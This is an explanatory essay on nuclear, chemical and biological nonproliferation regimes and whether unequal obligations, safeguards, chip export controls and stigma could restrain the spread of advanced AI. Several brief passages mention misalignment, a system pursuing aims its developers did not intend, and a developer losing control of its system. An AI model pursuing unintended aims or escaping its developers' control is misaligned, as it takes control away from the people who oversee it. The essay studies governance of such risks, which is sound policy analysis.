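# Partial Nonproliferation Regimes for Advanced AI: Safeguards, Export Controls and Stigma

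## What nonproliferation regimes are, and what one for AI would limit

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to actors that do not already have it. The main example is nuclear weapons. Under a 1968 treaty, five states keep theirs, almost every other state promises not to acquire any, and international inspectors check civilian nuclear plants for signs of cheating. A nonproliferation regime consists of rules like these, along with the inspections, the export controls and the stigma of breaking the rules.

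Interest in a similar regime for artificial intelligence (AI) grew in 2023. That May, the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need a counterpart of the nuclear inspectorate for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In the magazine Asterisk the same year, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, drew lessons from the nuclear comparison but thought it could break down quickly, because nuclear inspectors know which activities lead towards a bomb, but people had not agreed on which AI activities were unsafe.

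### Nonproliferation and its neighbours

Besides restricting who has a weapon, governments can cap how many its owners hold, eliminate it, or forbid only certain uses.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a nonproliferation agreement because it divides states by whether they may possess nuclear weapons. New START was an arms limitation agreement because it capped strategic nuclear forces that the United States and Russia already had. It expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament agreement because its members must destroy any chemical weapons they have. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon for the United Nations (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), gives the Inhumane Weapons Convention of 1981 as an example of a limit on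 use. That convention bans the use of certain conventional weapons, including mines and booby-traps.

Some proposals from American and Chinese experts would also limit how AI is used, without stopping anyone from building or buying a powerful model. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants an explicit ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

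Writers disagree about how nonproliferation, arms control and disarmament relate. Tulliu and Schmalberger put nonproliferation agreements and export controls under arms control, with disarmament as the only other category. *Theoretical foundations*, a chapter of an online course on the subject, treats the three as separate ideas with separate theories of what causes war. People who favour disarmament see weapons themselves as a cause. Nonproliferation rests on the more modest premise that the world is safer when few states have the weapon, partly because a state whose neighbour has the bomb is tempted to build its own.

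A nonproliferation regime can therefore succeed while arsenals grow. Strictly, proliferation is the spread of weapons to new holders, while growth among existing holders is arms build-up, which some specialists call "vertical proliferation". At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other, by Robichaud's figure, and very few other states had any. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, which is build-up by an existing nuclear power.

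### Three senses of "partial"

Nuclear nonproliferation is partial, and people mean at least three things by that.

The nuclear nonproliferation regime exempts some possessors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only five parties may have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

Another is that some states are not parties to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 2003 and is the only state to have used the exit clause, according to *Iran's Parliament Is Ready to Arrange Urgent Withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Profile. Iran was still a party in late November 2026, though its foreign ministry acknowledged a debate about whether to stay.

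A regime can also be partial in the sense that it permits some uses of the technology. The nuclear regime lets states without the bomb run reactors and even the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can produce bomb fuel. A state can therefore meet all its obligations and still come, in Robichaud's phrase, within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

Exemptions cause resentment, non-members can arm themselves or sell to others, and permitted uses help a state hide its progress towards a weapon. A regime can have one of these gaps without the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no state that has chemical weapons and has 193 members, yet it allows limited medical and research uses. Any regime for AI would almost certainly have to permit many uses, because people mostly use AI for ordinary civilian work.

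### The regimes that exist

Four arrangements recur in the debate about AI. The accounts here draw largely on the case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

- The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the measures by which inspectors check that nobody diverts declared nuclear technology to weapons. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.
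- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Besides routine visits, the OPCW can make a "challenge inspection" at short notice, which the inspected state may not refuse.
- The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate and no formal process of verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work.
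- The supplier groups are clubs of exporting states that agree on what to withhold and from whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Their guidelines bind nobody until each government writes them into its own export law.

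Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspection powers are essential, contrasting the IAEA and the OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The contrast gives their conclusion some support, but a handful of cases cannot settle it, and their own material includes a case that complicates it. Syria used chemical weapons while it belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has strong inspection powers.

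The nuclear treaty is also under strain, though its parties' obligations continue. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### Kennedy's warning and the nine nuclear powers

The usual evidence that the nonproliferation regime works is that a 1963 forecast did not come true. When a reporter asked John F. Kennedy on 21 March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban, he answered that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He then described a president in the 1970s facing a world of "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea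 and Israel. *Theoretical foundations* calls the gap between forecast and outcome a testament to the NPT. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) likewise credits "a robust nonproliferation regime" with containing the spread.

The regime may well deserve much of that credit, but the gap does not show it. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, and his forecast described what might happen if the effort failed. A limited test ban followed within months, so that condition did not hold for long.

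The study behind his numbers also gave a more cautious forecast than he did. Robichaud, citing a review of declassified documents, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. With the four existing nuclear states, that would have made twelve. China, India, South Africa and Israel did build the bomb, although South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Of the other four, Australia, Japan and West Germany had defence treaties with the United States, which gave them a reason to abstain that had little to do with inspectors.

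A deeper problem is that the forecasters assumed countries able to build atomic weapons would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making them once it was physically able to. There were only three nuclear powers at the time, too few to support a general rule. Robichaud reads the later record as showing that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. If a state never much wanted one, its abstention is weak evidence that the treaty it signed had an effect.

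The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the treaty itself achieved. Several states with active weapons programmes stayed out of the NPT at first, and Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Exporters tightened their controls only after India's nuclear test of 1974, and from then on only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built the bomb. But American and Soviet pressure on allies, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against acquisition were also at work in those decades. To separate the treaty's effect from these, one would have to compare states with similar motives and abilities but different commitments, not just the count of nine nuclear-armed states with a guess of twenty-five.

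### How an advanced AI model is made and passed on

A nuclear regime can focus on a few materials, chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium. Knowing how an AI model is made helps identify what the equivalent might be for AI.

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random. During training, the program takes in a stretch of text, predicts the next fragment of a word, or "token", compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and graded tasks, both to make it useful and to add model guardrails, which make it refuse dangerous requests.

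All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do it on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100, and they install thousands of them in data centres with heavy-duty power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The total computing power, or compute, that goes into a training run is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight per token. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

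6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 475 years, or 10,000 chips about 17 days. The largest training runs are much bigger.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it, which needed ten thousand chips. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model fills 200 gigabytes. One person can carry it out of the building on a portable drive, and whoever has the file can run it on one server with eight H100s.

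Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and charge customers to send it requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A company without its own chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, possibly in another country, to train or run a model.

### What could spread, and the harm in it

Chips, weights, methods and access could all proliferate, but they differ in how easily they can be controlled once they spread. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, and they age. Weights are a file, which nobody can recall once copies are in circulation. Methods are the papers, code and practical experience that a team needs to train a good model. They are unlikely to stay contained for long, judging by how quickly knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons escaped secrecy. Access to a finished model or to rented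 chips is the easiest to take back, because the provider can close the account.

Which of the four matters most depends on the harm being considered. Wasil and colleagues note that at a 2023 summit in Britain, more than 20 governments, including the United States and China, acknowledged two broad kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

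A state that wants a secret bomb has always needed skilled people. Allison and Herzog argue that language models may soon supply some of that expertise, both in designing a weapon and in hiding the work. They model the contest as a gap between a proliferator's ability to evade detection, which they set at 20 today, and the world's ability to detect, which they set at 50. Those starting values are assumptions, and they offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction. They also cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to build new technologies into their nuclear programmes. For a would-be regulator, their more troubling observation is that companies improve language models at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and that a model good at drug discovery also picks up some competence in weapons physics, so the same weights support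 both the permitted use and the forbidden one.

Limiting the spread of models would help against misuse by reducing the number of people who could attempt it, but it would do less about misalignment. A company in an exempt state could lose control of its own system even if no chip or file had crossed a border. Nonproliferation would help in that case only by leaving fewer developers to watch. Robichaud similarly argues that separating military from peaceful uses is not the main difficulty with AI, because safety researchers worry just as much about civilian systems.

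### The four mechanisms and their conditions

The nuclear nonproliferation regime restrains states through unequal obligations, safeguards, supplier controls and stigma. What conditions does each of these need to work, and do they hold for AI?

Unequal obligations last only if the states that forgo a technology get enough in return, such as an ally's protection or confidence that their neighbours will forgo it too. Most countries gave up little prosperity by renouncing nuclear weapons, but they might lose much more by renouncing the most capable AI, and it is unclear what the states that keep it could offer to compensate them.

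Safeguards work only if the forbidden activity leaves traces where inspectors can look. Allison and Herzog point out that the final assembly of a bomb can happen in a small laboratory, so monitoring has long focused on the production of bomb fuel, which requires large, visible plants. A big AI training run might be similarly visible, but a stolen copy of a model on one server would not be.

Supplier controls work only if there are few producers, the producers agree with one another, and their customers cannot make the goods themselves. Chips come much closer to meeting these conditions than model weights or methods do.

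Stigma works only if people recognise an act as shameful and their disapproval has consequences for whoever commits it. The nuclear taboo grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There has been no comparable event with AI, and the technology is expected to bring large civilian benefits, so a government that trains a powerful model may look to most of the world as if it is investing in its economy.

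## Unequal obligations and why states accept them

The NPT lets a state keep nuclear weapons only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines such a state as a "nuclear-weapon State". China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964. India did not test until 1974, so it could join only by renouncing its weapons. Changing the date would require amending the treaty, and Article VIII gives each of the five nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments.

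### What each side promises

- Under Article I, the five possessors promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state get them.
- Under Article II, everyone else promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, the non-possessors accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. All parties, including the five, may export such material and specialised equipment to non-possessors only if safeguards apply to it.
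- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how.
- Article V, now a dead letter, promised non-possessors cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that left out the cost of research.
- Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

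The non-possessors' obligations are much more specific. An early member had to start negotiating its safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring it into effect within another 18 months. The disarmament promise has no deadline, numerical target or provision for inspection, and the treaty does not cap the five arsenals or require inspections of the five states' own plants.

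Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It also set an initial term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons could previously have made renewal depend on progress towards disarmament, but their only formal threat now is to leave.

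Governments saw the imbalance from the start. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint by the American Society of International Law. The IAEA's printed roll call lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as voting against. India, Brazil, Argentina and France abstained, although the treaty would have allowed France to keep its nuclear weapons.

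### Why most states joined anyway

The official explanation is that states struck a bargain. As the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes it, non-possessors forgo the bomb, and in exchange the possessors help them with civil nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at the treaty's review conferences, adds that few people in the 1960s expected non-possessors to abstain for ever while a select group kept its weapons, so disarmament had to be part of the deal.

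The bargain is a better explanation of why governments signed the treaty than of why they stayed in it. The same study finds relatively little progress on disarmament since, yet only North Korea has left. If states had joined mainly in return for disarmament, more of them would presumably have left when so little followed. Access to civil nuclear technology is a likelier motive, but countries did not at first need the treaty to get it, since the United States was already sharing reactors in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme.

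Another explanation is that states wanted their rivals to stay unarmed. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk gives the example of nuclear-weapon-free zones, regional treaties whose members ban the bomb from their territory. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first of them, the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967. By joining both a zone and the NPT, a government could credibly show its neighbours that it was not seeking a bomb, and so avoid an arms race that neither side wanted. A state that left would put at risk its neighbours' compliance, on which this benefit depends, which helps explain why so few have left.

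Allies had a more direct reason to accept unequal obligations. The United States offered protection to countries in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional and cites archival work by the historian Jonathan Hunt, who found separate bargains within the alliances alongside the treaty's public one.

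In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) combine inducements and coercion in a single theory. They argue that widespread nonproliferation was possible only because the two superpowers colluded to coerce some states into compliance. Coercion demands many resources, so it was feasible only if most states complied voluntarily under the public bargain. On their account, the superpowers learned to collude after early proliferation had disrupted their own alliances. Coe and Vaynman document the collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and they find support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

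States probably had different reasons for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the number of members is little help in telling which reasons mattered. Membership grew from 46 to 91 by the first review conference in 1975, a year after India's nuclear test. That growth is consistent with governments joining because they feared their neighbours, but the major powers were also pressing their allies to join at the time.

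### A worked example with two rivals

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to forgo the bomb or build it. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival forgoes | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State forgoes | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for two rival states is that neither has the bomb. Being the only one with it is slightly worse, because the bomb is expensive and the rival will probably respond. The worst outcome for either state is to be unarmed against an armed rival.

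Let *p* be the probability that the state gives to its rival complying. Forgoing is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Forgoing pays if

4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* > 2/3.

A state that is 60 percent sure its rival won't build the bomb will still build one itself, even though it would prefer that neither had one. Its rival can reason the same way. Safeguards help by giving each state grounds to raise its estimate of *p*, the probability that the other won't build.

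Suppose an ally promises to protect the state if it forgoes the bomb and its rival arms. If the promise raises the state's payoff in that case from 0 to 1, forgoing is the better choice when *p* is above 1/2. Suppose instead that outside powers offer no guarantee but impose a penalty of 1 on any state that arms. The payoffs in the bottom row fall to 2 and 1, and forgoing is better when *p* is above 1/3. The penalty lowers the threshold more than a guarantee of the same size because it applies whatever the rival does, while the guarantee matters only if the rival arms. With both in place, forgoing is better at any *p* above zero, so the state needs almost no trust in its rival.

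However, a guarantee addresses only fear, and some states may want the bomb for the advantage it brings. If the 3 in the table becomes a 5, being the only armed state is the best outcome, and arming is the better choice at every value of *p*. A penalty of 2 still works, but no guarantee will win over a state that is certain its rival will comply, because that state doesn't expect to need protection.

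The example also shows why Coe and Vaynman's superpowers had to cooperate. If one punished a state for arming while the other shielded it, the penalty would disappear. If most states had the second set of payoffs, the superpowers would have had to threaten nearly every state.

### Did membership itself restrain anyone?

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies article *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Supporters credit the treaty with providing information that makes cheating riskier and with strengthening opponents of the bomb in domestic politics. But this record is weak evidence that the treaty works if most members never wanted nuclear weapons.

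Statistical studies are split on whether NPT members are less likely to proliferate. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's tally of 13 quantitative studies. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The data are poor. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when it began and ended. Few states have acquired nuclear weapons, and recoding a handful of those cases can change a study's findings.

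Selection is a harder problem, because governments decide whether to join partly on the basis of whether they want nuclear weapons. A government with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by signing, gains access to civil technology and avoids the scorn directed at holdouts. Another might want the bomb but sign under pressure from its allies, after which inspections and the threat of sanctions make building one harder. A third might sign sincerely, only for a later government to regret it. The treaty restrains governments only in the second and third cases, but all three look alike in a data set. Asking governments would not help, since one that wants a bomb has good reason to deny it.

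Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the best-known attempt to get around this. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and then paired members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and other variables. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a reduction of about five-sixths.

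Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but a secret desire for the bomb could well be that large. There is direct evidence that such motives affect which commitments states make. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, followed the 109 states eligible to join nuclear-weapon-free zones and found that those with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which have the most reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

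Comparing members with non-members can also bias results in the other direction, a problem that gets less attention. The comparison assumes that the regime affects only its members, but if Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers also pressured states that refused to join. Some of those states would then have forgone nuclear weapons because of the regime, yet the data would count them as non-members without weapons. A study that finds no difference between the two groups therefore does not show that the regime achieved nothing. Coe and Vaynman conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that it substantially reduced proliferation.

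The CSIS article suggests that the question may be impossible to answer with statistics, because membership is so closely tied to the other factors that drive a state's choice. Membership probably did restrain some states, since the matched comparison supports this and the threshold example gives a reason to expect it. The size of the effect is unknown because selection makes the treaty look more effective than it was, pressure on outsiders makes it look less effective, and nobody has measured both.

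### The fairness objection

Argentina called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed". Many other states without nuclear weapons criticised it as discriminatory and said it gave them too little protection, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances to accompany the treaty, but it offered much less protection than an alliance would.

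India's objection went further. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, soon to become its foreign minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in Foreign Affairs. He argued that Western countries evidently believed nuclear deterrence kept them safe, so they had no grounds to say it would not do the same for India.

A defender of the treaty can answer that unequal rules may still leave the weaker party better off. If the alternative to five nuclear powers is twenty-five, most non-possessors are safer with five. The cutoff date in Article IX stopped the number from growing and was not a reward for good conduct. This argument is a good one for a country whose rivals all lack nuclear weapons too, such as Argentina facing Brazil, provided that both comply.

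It is a poor answer for India. China had beaten India in a war in 1962, tested a bomb two years later and had a right under the treaty to keep it. In the worked example, *p* was zero, and India had no guarantee to compensate. The general benefits of nonproliferation would not have changed India's position in that rivalry. So the fairness objection is partly about status, but it also shows which states an unequal regime will have most trouble recruiting.

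The complaint has persisted because of the possessors' record on Article VI, and impatience with that record helped produce a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The disarmament language weakened during the 2026 NPT Review Conference. By the last day, negotiators had dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

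Even the weaker text failed to win consensus, so on 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, declined to put the eight-page draft forward. He said a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

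Accounts differ on why the conference failed. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament and notes that the members last agreed on a document in 2010. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022. The 2015 dispute was over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 dispute was over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Viet's account supports Goodman's explanation of why the talks failed, although the president also mentioned difficulties with other sections.

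The Iran dispute does bear on the unequal bargain, though. Iran argued that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a non-possessor's inspected facilities. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in 2025. Non-possessors can conclude either that accepting inspections does not protect a state from attack or that the possessors will act against a state they believe is cheating.

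*The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. Yet delegates declared their support for the treaty throughout the conference. Governments can evidently resent the treaty's terms for decades without leaving it.

### Would states accept unequal obligations for AI?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think a nonproliferation regime may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. Their version, "NPT+", would restrict the most advanced AI to a small club, set norms of use among members and compensate those left out. They call it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, but warn that it may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Judging by the NPT's history,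 NPT+ would depend on four premises.

One condition is that the possessors can be identified. A nuclear test shows clearly that a state has the bomb, and a bomb from 1945 would still destroy a city, whereas the systems that count as the most advanced AI keep changing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because only they can afford the largest training runs. He expects the compute threshold for extra scrutiny, which he put at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

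So a list for AI is possible, but it would not settle the matter as the 1967 date did. If the threshold stays fixed, more countries will reach it as chips improve. If it rises, the non-possessors are accepting a delay, since models forbidden one year will be permitted later. A delay may be easier to accept than permanent renunciation, but each revision would reopen the argument about which states count as possessors. States would also have to answer for the private companies that own most of the technology.

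The possessors also have to agree to restrain others, and this premise looks weakest at present. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in stopping further spread. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

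American controls on AI chips are closer to the situation of 1946. They are largely unilateral, and their main target is China, the other leading developer. Coe and Vaynman's theory, by contrast, describes two rivals who join forces against third parties. If one rival uses a rule to try to hold back the other, the other has no reason to help enforce it and a strong reason to offer third parties an alternative.

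Non-possessors would also need something valuable in return, and Belfield proposes access to chips. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would let countries import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic AI regulation. He argues that exporters would have more leverage than nuclear suppliers do, because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while nuclear dual-use goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Hatz describes a related proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits broadly and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out.

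Giving states chips in return for accepting restrictions has the same drawback as Atoms for Peace, because it hands over some of the capability that the regime is meant to contain. American reactor exports helped bring several countries closer to making bomb fuel. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing the technology's benefits through online access to models instead. The developer then keeps the weights and can block dangerous uses, but it can also cut off a customer country at any time. The country therefore depends on the developer's goodwill, whereas a reactor on its own soil would keep running after a dispute, at least until the fuel ran out.

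A sensible compromise would be for suppliers to promise access in advance, specifying quantities, prices and limited grounds for suspension, and to let some computing capacity be located in the recipient countries under inspection. Article IV of the NPT would be a bad model for the wording because its promise of the "fullest possible exchange" lets the supplier decide what is possible.

The last premise is that the advantage from leading in AI is limited enough for some states to accept second place. States without nuclear weapons could accept the nuclear hierarchy partly because a protected ally can be reasonably safe without its own bomb. If advanced AI merely makes its owners richer and somewhat stronger, the first set of payoffs in the worked example may apply, and inspections and guarantees could be enough. If states prefer being ahead to every other outcome, the payoffs resemble the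 second set, guarantees do little, and the regime depends on penalties.

Nobody knows which set applies. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That is discouraging for any limit on the leading states, but less of a problem for a regime that restrains only weaker states, which others can penalise. However, a government that believes the lead will be decisive has the same reason to refuse second place whether or not it is right.

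### Must the possessors bind themselves too?

The reasoning behind the NPT's disarmament promise applies to AI too. States without advanced AI also have an interest in how the states that have it build and test their models, because limiting its spread would not stop a company in an exempt state from losing control of its system.

The NPT's record is evidence that such a commitment is not indispensable. The nuclear powers' promise was vague and they did little to keep it, yet almost every member stayed. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that intrusive inspections have mostly applied to regional powers, and great powers have not submitted to anything similar. A regime that waits for the United States and China to accept equal inspections might never start.

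But the NPT could survive a broken promise because non-possessors got other things from it, above all neighbours without the bomb. With AI, non-possessors may gain much less from a neighbour's abstention and give up much more by abstaining themselves. The possessors' own restraint would therefore have to be a larger part of what they offer in return, and it would need to be easier to check than a promise to negotiate in good faith. For example, the possessors could agree to let outside evaluators test their largest models before release and to publish the results to all members. O'Keefe's plan moves in this direction by requiring participants to regulate their own developers, and so does the "plus" in NPT+.

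Hatz cautions that clubs of advanced states still risk deepening global inequality. Self-restraint would not remove that objection, since the club would still have the technology and everyone else would still depend on it. But self-restraint would give countries outside the club a reason to think the rules served some purpose besides preserving the club's lead.

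## What makes a technology controllable

An agreement between states on who may have a technology will do little unless suppliers have something to withhold and inspectors can recognise a violation. Chips, model weights and algorithms differ widely on both counts.

### Excludability, distinguishability and integration

Excludability is how far the holders of a resource can keep others from obtaining it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates computing power as highly excludable, because whoever has a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at once. Algorithms are much less excludable, since anyone can easily copy a published one. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

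Two other properties affect how easily inspectors can check compliance. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a prohibited use of a technology from a permitted one. Integration is how widely civilian industry and the armed forces rely on the technology. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed both ideas, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies them to AI. A missile silo is large, fixed and comparatively easy to identify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a factory full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places large clusters of AI chips between the two, because an observer can see the building and its power supply but not what the chips are being used for.

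| | Excludability | Distinguishability | Integration into civilian life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Medium | High | Low |
| Enriched uranium | High | Low to medium | Low |
| Fermenters | Low | Low | High |
| AI chips | High | Low to medium | High |
| Model weights | Medium, but almost none once published | Low | High |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | High |

The excludability ratings for chips, weights and algorithms follow Sastry and colleagues, and the other entries are rough judgements.

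The hardest technologies to control are widely used and have military and civilian uses that are difficult to tell apart. Inspectors then need a lot of access, which exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Military and civilian uranium enrichment are also hard to tell apart, but enrichment happens in a small, specialised industry, so governments can let inspectors in without revealing much about the rest of their economy or armed forces. AI chips are more like fermenters, which are both widely used and hard to classify as military or civilian.

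A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet long-range missiles were in hardened silos and satellites went up from well-known space centres, and the two governments agreed to limits on missiles without inspectors. Over the same period, peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989.

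AI developers might be able to make their systems more distinguishable. Hatz describes Hickey's argument, based on a 1987 missile treaty, that developers should build in technical differences between permitted and restricted systems so that inspectors can later tell them apart.

### Who drew the nuclear line?

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because there are "hard lines" between its peaceful and military uses. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium, and the United States pursues energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries to keep power generation separate from enrichment. AI models have no such line, since a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

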